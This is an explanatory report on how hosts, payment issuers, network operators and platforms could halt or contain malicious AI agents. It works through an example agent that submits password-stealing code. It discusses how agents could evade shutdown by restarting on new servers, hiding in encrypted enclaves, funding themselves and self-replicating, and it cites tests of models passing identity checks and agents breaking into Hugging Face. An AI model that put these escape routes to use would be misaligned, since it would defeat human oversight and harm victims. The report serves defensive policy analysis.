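Perez found no AI governance instrument that fully sets out what to preserve after a halt or when operation may resume. Anthropic set one precedent for resuming after it withdrew two models in June 2026. It restored access in stages, after training a filter to block the method of bypassing safeguards that had prompted the government's order. A host could likewise reconnect a server once an honest customer had removed a hijacked agent and replaced the stolen keys.

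### How quickly an agent can return

An operator who has kept a copy of the agent program can rent another server and start again. Downloading the model doesn't take long. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, the download takes:

8 × 10^12 / 10^10 = 800 seconds

That is about 13 minutes. A connection one tenth as fast would take a little over two hours.

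If the operator restarts the agent after every suspension, then:

share of time the agent runs = T / (T + R)

Here T is the time a host takes to suspend the agent, and R is the time the operator takes to restart it. If the host needs 24 hours and the operator needs two, the agent runs 92% of the time. A host that responded within an hour would cut this to 33%. If the host still took a day but the operator needed three days to open a new account, the agent would run 25% of the time. An operator who keeps a spare server running at another company can restart the agent almost immediately (R is close to zero), so the two hosts would have to act together.

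The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule from the US Commerce Department, also notes that attackers can quickly move to replacement servers, which makes them harder for the government to track. The rule would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, which could lengthen R.

### Inference providers

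In the provider-served arrangement, the inference provider can best see what the agent is trying to do. If it keeps the logs that Chocron and colleagues recommend searching, its staff can read the request for a password-stealing function, confirm the complaint and suspend a single account. They could also block only the requests for malicious code. A provider that keeps no prompts can still filter calls automatically as they arrive.

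A victim first has to find the right inference provider, since the address behind the submissions belongs to the machine that runs the agent program. The tracing protocol is one way to do this. If the program runs on a rented machine, the host may be able to find the provider faster by checking traffic records for the one the machine keeps contacting, unless the operator sends the calls through a proxy. If the host finds the provider and privacy law allows it, the host could alert the provider before suspending the machine. The operator would then lose the program and access to the model at the same time.

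Some inference providers rent their machines from larger cloud companies, so a complaint about an agent can reach the cloud company by mistake. Shutting off those machines would also cut off every other customer they serve. The cloud company should pass the complaint to the inference provider, which can close just the account the agent uses.

### Cloud hosts

A cloud host has a limited view of what its customers do. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a host can probably tell how much computing a customer has used, and whether the customer is training a model or running one, from billing records and basic hardware measurements, without reading the customer's code or data. The host can't tell from this information what data the customer used for training or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

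The example agent's server would look like any other machine that runs a model day and night, such as one that answers questions for an online shop. The host could not pick it out from usage records, although it could use them to check a complaint. Heim and colleagues also suggest that providers disable AI systems that behave like a computer worm, which copies itself from machine to machine. A host is more likely to notice a worm without a complaint, because each new copy produces unusual connections.

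### Machines whose contents the host cannot read

A host can ordinarily copy a virtual machine's memory and read it, even if its own policy forbids this. In a trusted execution environment, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that the host can't extract, so the host can't read the copy. The processor can also sign a statement of which software it has loaded, a process called attestation. The customer checks this statement remotely before sending the machine any secrets.

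If the example agent ran in such an environment, the host could not read its instructions or find the key to its account at the code-hosting site. The host would still know who pays for the machine, how large it is, how long it has run and which addresses it contacts. The host also supplies the machine's electricity, processor time and network connection, so it can halt the machine even though it cannot inspect it, if it is willing to rely on outside evidence such as the maintainer's report.

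Investigators would recover less from the machine afterwards. Pausing it preserves only encrypted memory, and switching it off normally destroys the key. Investigators would depend on account records and on logs from the services the agent had used.

Heim and colleagues think this technology could help with oversight by letting customers prove facts about their work without revealing confidential data. For example, an operator could prove that a server runs an unaltered copy of a particular open-weight model. But that would reveal little about the agent, since the same model can write legitimate bug fixes and password-stealing functions. The proof would also have to cover the agent program and its instructions, which a malicious operator would not volunteer.

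### Graphics processors rented from strangers

A GPU marketplace connects people who own graphics processors (GPUs) with people who want to rent them. On Vast.ai, for example, the machine may be in a data centre or belong to an individual. If the code-hosting site traced the example agent to a machine in someone's home, the public register would lead to that person's internet provider, and the owner rather than the renter might look like the culprit.

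When an agent runs on a machine rented through a marketplace, the machine's owner can stop it immediately by ending the rental or unplugging the machine, but often doesn't know who the renter is. The marketplace company has the renter's account and payment details and can bar the renter from every machine it lists. A victim who knows that a marketplace is involved should contact both the company and the owner.

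Decentralised compute networks may have no central company that can act on complaints. On Akash Network, software matches renters with machine owners, and a blockchain records the leases. A wallet address may be all that identifies a renter. An owner who receives a complaint can end one lease, but the renter can take out another with a different owner, and nobody is in charge of closing the renter's account across the network.

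Few individuals own a server that can run a trillion-parameter model at a useful speed, so an operator who rents from individuals is largely limited to smaller models.

### The argument for identity checks

Abuse reports come after the harm has begun, but know-your-customer (KYC) checks could deter some operators beforehand and make others easier to find. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed such checks for AI computing in 2023. They argued that governments can control rented computing more precisely than chips already sold, because a provider can limit how much computing a customer gets and suspend access at any time.

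Heim and colleagues developed this into a general case for compute providers as intermediaries between governments and AI companies. Governments already require airlines to verify passengers and refuse boarding to some, and banks to verify customers and stop illicit transfers. Compute providers are in a similar position, since AI developers often rent hardware that would be very expensive to build. They propose that compute providers help secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing and, in some cases, restrict access.

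### American rules in late 2026

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, including those on free trials. Companies would collect at least a name, postal address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and the network addresses from which the customer uses the account, and keep these records for two years after the account closed or was last active. Separately, they would have to report foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

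The Department does not appear to have finalised either duty. Its consultation closed on April 29, 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* listed no later step in spring 2026. Another tracker, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, listed the rule as proposed. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that called for the training reports.

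A later rule on remote access to advanced chips aims instead to stop companies from China and certain other countries from renting chips abroad that they may not import. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), it took effect on November 19, 2026, and is open for comment until January 18, 2027. Data centres need a licence to give such companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that the limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

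The November rule also expands customer checks. Chip suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre serves companies from the listed countries and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign, as the law firm Jones Day explains in *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A data centre may have to investigate its customers' customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register had already made similar checks a condition of some licences to export chips to China. Under that rule, the final recipient must screen for unauthorised remote users.

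The new rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Department used to advise that providing computing power was not itself subject to export controls. The Department had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its authority to cloud services but has not become law.

| Measure | Customers concerned | Minimum computing power | Does it cover the example agent on a rented server? |
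|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks proposed in 2024 | Foreign customers of American cloud companies | None | Yes, if the operator is foreign and the host American |
| Training reports proposed in 2024 | Foreign customers training large models | A technical standard set by the Department | No |
| Remote-access rule of November 2026 | Companies based in China and other listed countries | About 750 advanced chips | Probably not |

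### Whether the checks would reach a single agent

Checks on large customers miss most agents. Barnett notes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Heim and colleagues likewise designed their scheme for customers whose computing costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. If an operator rents eight chips at, say, $3 an hour each, a month costs:

8 × $3 × 24 × 30 = $17,280

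The November rule's limit is about 94 times those eight chips. It applies to the total number of chips that all companies from the listed countries use in one data centre, so a small customer could still face questions at a busy one. But the questions would be about who owns the customer, so an American criminal's agent would raise no concern.

The identity checks proposed in 2024 have no minimum rental size, so they could apply to an operator who rents one small server. Because they also cover proxy services, an operator who runs the agent on their own hardware but sends its traffic through an American proxy might have to give a name.

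The proposed identity checks would probably not cover inference providers, because the proposal applies to services on which customers can run software they choose, and an inference provider usually offers only a fixed set of models. An operator could buy model calls without an identity check and run the agent program on a home computer.

The proposal also requires companies to collect details from every customer but to verify only the foreign ones. A foreign criminal could try to avoid verification by claiming to be American. The Department asked for comments on whether the required details would be enough to tell foreign and American customers apart. Cloud firms told The Record that sophisticated attackers could easily use false identities to deceive even companies that do check.

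Identity checks can be worthwhile even if some criminals get past them. An operator whose accounts keep getting shut down would need a new identity for each replacement, and getting stolen documents takes money and time, so the agent would take longer to return. Accounts opened under false identities also leave records of payments and login addresses that investigators can compare. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, consider the identity requirement an important step despite its limitations. They advise against monitoring AI training until American allies agree to matching rules.

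### What the checks would cost

The proposed rule would require everyone who rents a server to hand over personal details so that a few criminals might be easier to find. ITIF, a technology think tank, warns in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that creating and sharing these records would put customers' privacy at risk. It also expects the rule to be ineffective and to make American cloud companies less competitive. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, argues that the rule could harm national security.

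The Department tried to limit the burden. It did not require national identification numbers, let each company design its own checks according to risk, and offered exemptions to companies with good programmes against abuse. It estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The upper figure included every telecommunications reseller in the country.

That estimate doesn't seem to count individuals who rent out their own graphics processors. The proposal could still cover them, because it defines a provider as any American person or company that offers such computing. Few of them could check identity documents properly or store them safely. A marketplace company could do this better on their behalf.

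Hosts could instead ask for identification only after a credible complaint. This would be less burdensome, since most customers would never have to show a document. An honest operator could provide identification and get the suspended server back, while a criminal would probably abandon it. This wouldn't prevent the first attack, but it would slow the attacker's return each time if hosts also required identification for new accounts that resembled the suspended one.

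### Resellers and foreign hosts

A reseller buys computing from a cloud company and resells it under its own name, so the cloud company's records lead only to the reseller. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that foreign resellers might not record who their customers are. Under its proposal, an American cloud company would have to require its foreign resellers to check their customers' identities. If a reseller failed to do so or there were signs of malicious activity, the company would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

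This leaves out hosts with no American supplier and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. The Commerce Secretary could restrict American cloud accounts for customers from a country that many attackers use. But the Secretary would first have to investigate and consult other departments, and a restriction would start 30 days after publication. This might put pressure on a negligent country over time, but it is too slow to stop a particular agent. Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme needs several countries to adopt it, since AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker rules.

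Driving attackers to foreign servers may still help their victims. The Record reports that Chinese and Russian hackers rent American servers partly because a domestic address lets them blend in with ordinary traffic, and because the National Security Agency is not allowed to monitor American networks. Attackers lose both advantages when they use a foreign server. The example agent would lose less, since open-source projects accept contributions from all over the world.

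### Suspending the wrong customer

A host can suspend an innocent customer if the report is forged, if it gives the wrong time for an IP address that has changed hands, or if someone has hijacked the customer's model server. Hijacking is easy to miss because the traffic did come from the customer's machine. If that server also runs a clinic's booking system, switching it off could do more harm than the agent would.

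The 2024 proposal would require companies to help customers who wrongly fail an identity check or whose details a criminal has used to open an account. It doesn't extend this to customers who lose a server over a mistaken abuse report. A host can reduce the damage from a mistaken report by starting with the narrowest measure that works. In the example, it could copy the disk, then block only the server's connections to the code-hosting site and ask the customer for an explanation. The host has to copy the disk first because blocking those connections would alert a malicious operator.

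The host also has a financial reason to wait, since it loses revenue when it suspends a customer, while other people bear the harm if it does nothing. A legal duty to review well-documented reports within a fixed time would counter this. Hosts would then need protection from lawsuits over good-faith suspensions, and customers would need a quick way to appeal. Otherwise, the safest course for a host would be to suspend every customer who attracted a complaint.

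## Payment providers, and agents that fund themselves

An operator who loses a server can rent another one, but somebody has to pay for it. A bank or stablecoin issuer can block the payment without examining the agent or its model, and sometimes without learning the operator's name, as long as it knows which card or wallet the money comes from.

### What an agent has to pay for

The example agent's largest expense is usually running the model. The estimates below assume that it works around the clock for 30 days, or 720 hours, and that its network address costs $20 a month. A rented processor with 80 GB of memory costs an assumed $3 an hour. For a model run by an inference provider, the table uses about $1 an hour, a figure *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites from the Chinese developer MiniMax. MiniMax claims that figure for certain configurations of its M2.5 model, and a busy agent could cost more.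 A home computer that draws 500 watts uses 360 kilowatt-hours a month, which costs $54 at an assumed $0.15 per kilowatt-hour.

| Hosting arrangement | Monthly cost | What happens if payments for rented services stop |
|---|---|---|
| Provider-served | $740 | Model calls fail when the credit runs out or the provider suspends the account |
| Rented-server, one processor (120 billion parameters) | $2,180 | The host shuts the machine down when the credit or grace period ends |
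| Rented-server, eight processors (a trillion parameters) | $17,300 | The same |
| Own-hardware | $74 | The rented address lapses, but the model and program keep running |
| Hijacked-machine | $20 | The rented address lapses, but the machine's owner still pays for the computing |

Rental prices vary. The eight-processor server, including the address, would cost $11,540 a month at $2 an hour per processor and $23,060 at $4.

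How soon a cutoff halts the agent depends on how the operator pays. With prepaid credit:

time left = remaining credit / cost per hour

A $300 credit lasts 12.5 days at $1 an hour, but only 12.5 hours on eight processors that together cost $24 an hour. If the provider bills after use, the agent can run until the bill is due and the provider stops waiting for payment. The agent that tried to scan DN42 ran up more than $6,500 in charges in about a day. Anyone who blocks an agent's funds should therefore also alert the provider, which can suspend the account before a payment fails.

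### Cards and bank accounts

When an operator pays by card, the bank that issued the card normally knows the customer's name, and the inference provider or host knows which account the payment was for. Either can stop the next payment. American banks must not tell customers that they have reported a suspicious transaction, so a report to the authorities need not alert the operator.

The maintainer who found the hidden function can't start with the bank, because a pseudonym on a code-hosting site doesn't reveal whose card pays the bills. The police would first have to find the provider, which could then identify the card the operator used. By that point the provider could already have suspended the account, but blocking the card would still make it harder for the operator to open a new one elsewhere.

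If the account is paid for with a stolen card, the bank can reverse the charges once the card's owner disputes them, which gives the provider a financial reason to close the account. But the owner may take weeks to notice the charges.

Agents don't need cryptocurrency to make payments. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how the two technologies combine, notes that agents have also used conventional payment systems through software. But an agent without an operator would struggle to open a bank account because it has no legal identity. *Self-Sovereign Agent* predicts that such agents will rely on services that accept cryptocurrency, and names the inference provider OpenRouter as one that already does.

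### How an issuer freezes an address

A stablecoin is a program on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The program records how many tokens each address holds, and whoever has an address's secret key can send its tokens elsewhere. The largest issuers, Tether and Circle, can also block an address using a command they built into the program.

Suppose the operator of the example agent pays the hosting company in Tether's token, USDT. A freeze would go roughly like this:

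1. The hosting company gives the police the record of a payment, and the public ledger shows which address sent it.
2. Investigators check whether the operator controls that address. It may instead belong to an exchange that holds money for thousands of customers. Freezing it would then lock up everybody's funds, so the police would ask the exchange to block one customer.
3. The police, or a court, send the address to Tether with the evidence or an order, and Tether decides whether to act.
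4. Authorised staff sign a transaction that adds the address to a blacklist.
5. Once the blockchain has recorded the transaction, the USDT program rejects any attempt to send tokens from the address.

After a freeze, the operator still has the secret key and can see the tokens, but can't spend them. Anyone else can see the freeze. EconoTimes' *Tether Blocks Five Ethereum Addresses Holding 24.35 Million USDT* (2026) reports that five blacklist entries appeared on the Ethereum blockchain on November 9, 2026, all in the same block (a batch of new entries). Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so nearly all the time needed to freeze tokens is spent tracing the address and deciding on the request.

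A freeze affects only the tokens at that address. The agent can still use any credit its operator has already bought, and the operator can pay the next bill from a different wallet.

### How quickly issuers act, and for whom

On October 29, 2026, a theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, tested how quickly the issuers could freeze stolen funds. The blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs estimates that the thief moved $6.36 billion, most of it in about 20 minutes (IBTimes UK, *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets*). Tether claims it froze its share within 30 minutes (The Paypers, *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack*, 2026). Ari Redbord of TRM Labs says Tether and Circle both made their freezes within roughly the first hour (EconoTimes, *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds*, 2026).

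Four issuers together froze about $2.67 billion in stablecoins, or 42% of the total. TRM Labs estimated that the thief still held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer. Khaleej Times' *Crypto exchange Binance freezes assets after $6.3 billion security breach* (2026) reported that Binance had located only about $3 billion by the next day.

Issuers can also freeze funds before the authorities publish anything. The Paypers reports that in April 2026 Tether froze more than $344 million at two addresses on information from American officials, who added the addresses to their sanctions list the next day. Freezing the funds first gives the holder no public warning, which would also help against a malicious operator.

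All of these sums are far larger than an agent's budget. Tether says it has helped three American agencies freeze more than 3,590 wallets holding about 1.6 billion USDT. The average is about $446,000 per wallet, which would rent the eight-processor server for more than two years. These figures are weak evidence that an issuer would act quickly on a wallet holding $740, although a few very large wallets may account for much of the total, in which case Tether may have frozen many small ones too.

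Issuers may also differ in how readily they help. Fortune (2026) reported that, after a theft from the exchange Drift, Nicky Scannella of the marketing group Superteam USA swapped $45,000 of Circle's USDC for Tether's USDT to reward Tether's behaviour and punish Circle's. USDC's supply on the affected blockchain fell only slightly the next day, so customers put little commercial pressure on Circle.

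### Freeze orders under the GENIUS Act

The GENIUS Act, an American stablecoin law signed in July 2025, requires licensed issuers to obey lawful orders to seize, freeze or destroy their tokens or prevent their transfer, and to have the technical ability to do so. American trading platforms may offer a foreign issuer's stablecoin only if that issuer can and does comply with such orders. The Act takes effect no later than January 18, 2027.

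An order must describe the tokens or accounts with reasonable particularity and be open to review or appeal, but it doesn't have to name the operator. Unlike orders under most of the AI laws in Perez's survey, it goes to a party that is easy to find, since the issuer is a company with an address and a licence it could lose.

The maintainer can't issue such an order and would have to persuade a court or federal agency to issue one. The Act also doesn't require an issuer to investigate what a customer's agent does with the computing it buys.

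### Money and code without an owner

An operator can avoid issuers by holding bitcoin or ether, but exchanges can still block those assets when someone tries to convert them into ordinary money. Redbord says recovering the rest of the Binance money depends on finding it at exchanges in time for authorities to secure it. An agent that pays its host directly in bitcoin doesn't need an exchange. The host can refuse the payment, but nobody can freeze the wallet.

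Even ether can sometimes be frozen. IBTimes UK reports that after the Binance theft, Arbitrum's Security Council froze 8,426 ether, worth about $18 million at the next day's price. Arbitrum is a separate network built on top of Ethereum, and its council has emergency powers there that nobody has over Ethereum itself.

Sanctions have a different limit when the target is code that no one owns. In August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of programs on Ethereum that mix many users' money to hide where it came from. North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen funds. Six users sued, and in November 2024 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled in their favour in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*.

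The Treasury had relied on a law that lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest. Tornado Cash's developers had permanently given up the ability to change some of its programs. The court held that these programs were not property, because nobody could own or control them or exclude others from using them. It also noted that anyone with an internet connection could still use them despite the sanctions. The judges left it to Congress to update the law, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

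The ruling gives little protection to an AI agent. A language model is far too large to run on a blockchain, so the agent needs a server, which somebody owns and can switch off. The agent's tokens are also property. *Van Loon* matters more for unchangeable programs that an agent might use to hide or move its money. If the example operator sent payments through one, the Treasury could still sanction the operator but not the program, at least in the Fifth Circuit.

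### What a self-funding agent would need

An agent without an operator has to earn its own keep. *Self-Sovereign Agent* calls an agent economically self-sustaining when its expected revenue at least covers its costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

Here E[R] is expected revenue over a chosen period. The costs are for running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees and repeating failed attempts. The paper divides the path to independence into four levels.

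| Level | What the agent can do | How someone could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools at a sponsor's expense | The sponsor ends the program or revokes its credentials |
| 2 | Earn enough to cover its costs | The host shuts the server down, or a provider closes an account, whatever the agent's balance |
| 3 | Copy itself to new machines | Hosts remove copies faster than the agent makes them |
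| 4 | Change its own methods and code in response to countermeasures | Several providers would have to act together and keep adapting |

Money alone gets an agent only to level 2. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* likewise points out that whoever runs the servers can still shut the agent down, even in projects that advertise wallets as a source of autonomy.

There is little evidence that agents can earn enough to cover their running costs. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites a developer's claim that an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. At $1 an hour, running the agent continuously for a week would cost $168, leaving $32 before other expenses. Renting the eight-processor server for a week would cost $4,032. The money also came through a platform, which could have withheld it.

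In a test of freelance projects that the paper also cites, agents completed 2.5% to a professional standard. If each attempt costs $10 and only successful work earns a fee, the agent breaks even at:

$10 / 0.025 = $400 per project

The test dates from 2025, and newer models probably do better. At a 10% success rate, $100 would be enough, as long as clients kept hiring an agent that failed at 90% of its jobs. An agent could earn more from crime. *Self-Sovereign Agent* warns that an agent built only to maximise income might drift into spam or phishing, even if its developer intended neither.

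### Existing agents with their own wallets

Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, interviewed thirteen people who build or study agents that hold their own cryptographic keys, and analysed ten public talks. The best-known example is Truth Terminal, a chatbot launched in June 2024 that obtained $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Its fans then created a token whose market value peaked at $1 billion. Truth Terminal's creator, Andy Ayrey, considered setting up a trust with human trustees to hold the chatbot's assets and guide it.

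Builders told the researchers that removing human control is part of the appeal, because investors don't have to fear that a person will steal their money. One developer had sealed an agent in a trusted execution environment so that even he could not open its email or social media accounts. But a person or group may still hold the keys that authorise updates, and whoever holds them may be able to stop the agent.

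Many of these agents are less independent than their publicity suggests. One interviewee said that the models do not run on the blockchain and the agents act through centralised platforms, so "the entity of the agent is not decentralized per se." Hu and colleagues add that an agent that calls a provider's model can lose access if the provider bans the account. Because most interviewees worked on such projects, the interviews are better evidence of builders' motives than of how well their agents would survive an attempt to stop them.

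Little had changed by 2026. *Self-Sovereign Agent* found that most existing projects depended on a single source of income, typically a speculative token, and that no fully self-sovereign agents existed yet. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) classifies projects by autonomy and by how they establish trust. It places agents that pay for themselves from blockchain revenue in one of the emptiest parts of its classification, but calls that part rich in opportunity, so it may attract developers.

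How an agent's copies share money affects how easily an issuer can stop them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* predicts that early developers will want the profits, so they will prefer either one wallet shared by all copies or separate wallets that pay them a share. If the copies share a wallet, an issuer can cut them all off with one freeze, and payments to the developer may lead investigators to a person. If every copy keeps its own wallet, investigators have to trace each one. The paper also suggests letting courts freeze or seize such agents' assets and requiring insurance or a bond, while keeping the people who enable an agent liable.

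### Tests of obtaining resources and making copies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models have the skills an agent would need to spread without help. Its benchmark, RepliBench, covers obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it and keeping the copy running. The tasks, which are simplified and take place in controlled environments, include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

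AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 groups of tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two leading models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto the new machines and keep access to them.

The 2025 paper that introduced RepliBench reported that models could rent cloud computing but had difficulty passing identity checks. With ten attempts at each task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model then, had a better than even chance of success in 15 of the 20 task groups, but in only nine on the hardest versions. Ten attempts are generous, since a real bank might block an applicant after the second or third. The later report doesn't give a separate result for identity checks, so it is unclear whether models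 still had difficulty with them in summer 2025.

An agent in the real world would have to complete the whole sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of completing each of the four stages, and the stages were independent, its chance of completing all four would be 0.6^4, or about 13%. An agent running on an open-weight model can skip the first stage, because anyone can download the weights, which raises the chance to 0.6^3, or about 22%. These numbers only illustrate how the stages combine, since AISI's average doesn't mean that every stage has a 60% success rate, and agents can retry. AISI's results also predate the models of 2026, which could succeed considerably more often.

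### Whether authorities could cut off the money

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, examined what agents with these skills might do. It found no decisive barrier to their spreading widely. It estimated that agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the market for one common kind of email fraud. METR also consulted specialists and concluded that competent agents could probably hide most of their computing clusters from the authorities.

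One counterargument is that the authorities don't have to find the clusters if they can stop agents from paying for them. Fraud is hard to prevent because anyone with an email account is a potential victim, but computing has far fewer sellers, and they can ask who is buying. At the prices assumed above, $100 million a year would rent about 480 eight-processor servers. A single customer renting that many would attract attention, and splitting the order among hundreds of accounts would create hundreds of payments for investigators to compare.

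That argument holds better for a large population of agents than for a few. No general identity requirement for American cloud customers was in force in late 2026, and an agent needs only one willing seller, possibly in another country. It could also buy chips outright, leaving no rental payments to block. *Self-Sovereign Agent* accepts that control by cloud companies and governments could make such agents rarer but doubts it could eliminate them.

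The race between copying and removal can be written as:

N(t) = N(0) × e^((s − r)t)

Here N is the number of running copies, s is the rate at which each copy makes new ones, r is the rate at which others shut each copy down, and t is time. Suppose there are ten copies and each makes a new one every ten days on average. If providers remove each copy after an average of 20 days, about 45 will be running a month later. If they remove each copy after an average of eight days, fewer than five will be left. Running 45 copies at $1 an hour each would cost $32,400 a month, so an agent short of money would stop adding copies well before it reached that number. Freezing its wallets lowers s, and faster suspensions raise r.

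As far as is publicly known, METR's scenario had not happened by late 2026. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face that July never had to fund themselves, so the break-in better supports METR's worry about capable agents acting together than its claim that such agents could fund themselves and stay hidden.

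## Network operators and the online services an agent uses

An agent on its operator's own hardware keeps running when its payments stop, but to do harm it still needs an internet connection and usually accounts with online services. The companies that provide these can contain the agent by preventing it from reaching its targets. Containment leaves the agent's program and model running, whereas a halt stops the program or the model.

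Suppose the operator of the example agent runs everything on a home computer. The computer connects through an ordinary internet line to the rented address, which relays the agent's submissions to the code-hosting site. Several companies along this route could interfere.

| Who acts, and on what | Who can ask | Evidence needed | What else is cut off | How soon the agent can return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
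| Access provider: a subscriber's line | Anyone can complain, and a court can order it | The address, the exact time and a record of the harm | Everyone else who uses the line | Within minutes, over a mobile phone |
| Transit network: traffic to or from an address | Usually another network or a court | Signs of a large attack | Everyone who shares the address | Once the operator rents another address |
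| Content-delivery network: requests to the websites it serves | Those websites | Logs of the requests | Other visitors with the same address | Once the operator rents another address |
| Domain registrar or registry: a name | Anyone can complain, and a court can order it | Proof that the name is used for malware or phishing | Any website and email under that name | Within minutes, under a new name |
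| Platform: an account | Any user | The harmful posts or submissions | The account's other work | Within minutes, but without the account's history |

### The subscriber's line

The code-hosting site's logs lead to the company that rents out the address. That company's logs may show which home address connected to the relay, and a public register identifies the access provider. Some providers share one public address among many customers, so investigators may also need the port number to tell their connections apart. Chan and colleagues note that access providers can share user information in a criminal investigation. They would normally refuse to give a subscriber's name to a volunteer maintainer.

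The access provider has little evidence of its own. The connection to the relay is encrypted, and it carries little traffic because the model runs in the house. If the provider suspended the line, a phone's data connection could easily carry that traffic instead. Suspension would also cut off the rest of the household and warn a malicious operator that somebody had found the address, so the provider should consult the police first.

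### Transit and content-delivery networks

Transit networks carry traffic between other networks. They can discard everything sent to or from a particular address, as they do when someone floods a website with traffic. But they can't read encrypted connections, so they couldn't tell the agent's submissions from an honest developer's.

A content-delivery network answers requests on a website's behalf and often filters its visitors. It usually decrypts the requests, so it can examine their contents. If the code-hosting site uses one, the network can block the agent there and on its other customers' sites. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) cites a count that 22.7% of websites used Cloudflare, one of the largest such companies, in May 2026. Even if Cloudflare blocked the agent everywhere it could, the agent could still reach more than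 three quarters of websites.

### Domain names

The hidden function may use a domain name to find the server that collects the stolen passwords, though the agent doesn't need one to submit code. The registrar that sold the name, or the registry that runs an ending such as .com, can suspend the name. Since April 2024, contracts with ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, have required registrars to respond to actionable evidence of malware or phishing. These contracts don't cover country endings such as .de.

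Blocking the domain name helps people who have already installed the code in much the same way as shutting down the server would, but it can take hours to work fully because computers store the results of earlier lookups. An operator can also build backup names into the function. Early versions of the Conficker worm tried 250 new names a day, so registries had to block names before the worm used them. Meanwhile, the agent can keep submitting code that contains a new name.

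### Accounts on platforms

The code-hosting site needs the least outside help because the malicious change is on its own servers. Its staff can read the change, close the account that submitted it and warn every project that received a submission from that account. They can also look for other accounts with the same network address or recovery email.

The operator can open a new account quickly, but it won't have a record of accepted changes, and maintainers have good reason to check a newcomer's work more carefully. An email provider can slow the operator further by closing the agent's mailbox. Many platforms email a confirmation link to anyone who opens an account, so without the mailbox the agent may be unable to open new accounts or recover old ones. Accounts that are already open would usually keep working.

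### What a contained agent can still do

After the code-hosting site closes the agent's account, the agent can try another account or site. Even without a connection, it can keep writing malicious changes. If it writes 20 a day and stays offline for ten days, it will have 200 ready to submit when it reconnects. A badly written program might crash after repeated errors, but outsiders can't count on that.

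Outsiders also can't easily tell whether an agent has halted or is only contained. When its submissions stop, the operator may have switched it off, or the agent may be working under a new name.

Containment works well if the agent can harm only one target. An agent that floods a single company's website is harmless once the company can keep it out. The example agent has thousands of possible targets, so keeping it away from one project or site protects only the people who depend on that target.

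### Rate limits and human-only rules

A service can also restrict agents before anyone complains, most simply with a rate limit. If a new account can submit only two changes a day, an agent needs 25 accounts to submit 50 a day. If the site closes each account after an average of five days, the operator has to open five new ones every day.

Chan and colleagues suggest strict limits for human users and looser ones for declared agents, which would give honest operators a reason to identify their agents. According to the security vendor CHEQ, the online shop platform Shopify announced a similar incentive in May 2026, allowing agents to qualify for higher limits by signing their requests.

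Some services could ban agents altogether, as Matplotlib bans contributions without human involvement. Few websites could ban all automated visitors, because that would block search engines. Cloudflare attributed 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026 to bots, while the French technology group Thales put their share of traffic at 53% (Fortune, 2026). There is no standard measure because no company can observe the whole web.

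### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth is a protocol that lets a website recognise an agent by its digital signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works:

1. The operator creates a private key for signing requests and a matching public key for checking the signatures.
2. The operator publishes the public key in a directory, which is a file at a web address that the operator controls.
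3. For each request, the agent program signs the name of the website it is contacting, the directory's address, and the times when the signature was made and when it expires. It sends the signature with the request.
4. The website fetches the directory, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature with the public key.
5. If the signature is valid, the website applies its own rules for that directory address. It may admit the agent, limit it or block it.

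A valid signature proves that someone with a key from that directory signed the request, but it doesn't show who runs the agent or whether it is harmless. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest agents that want websites to recognise them, and they accept that an agent can abandon one address and set up another.

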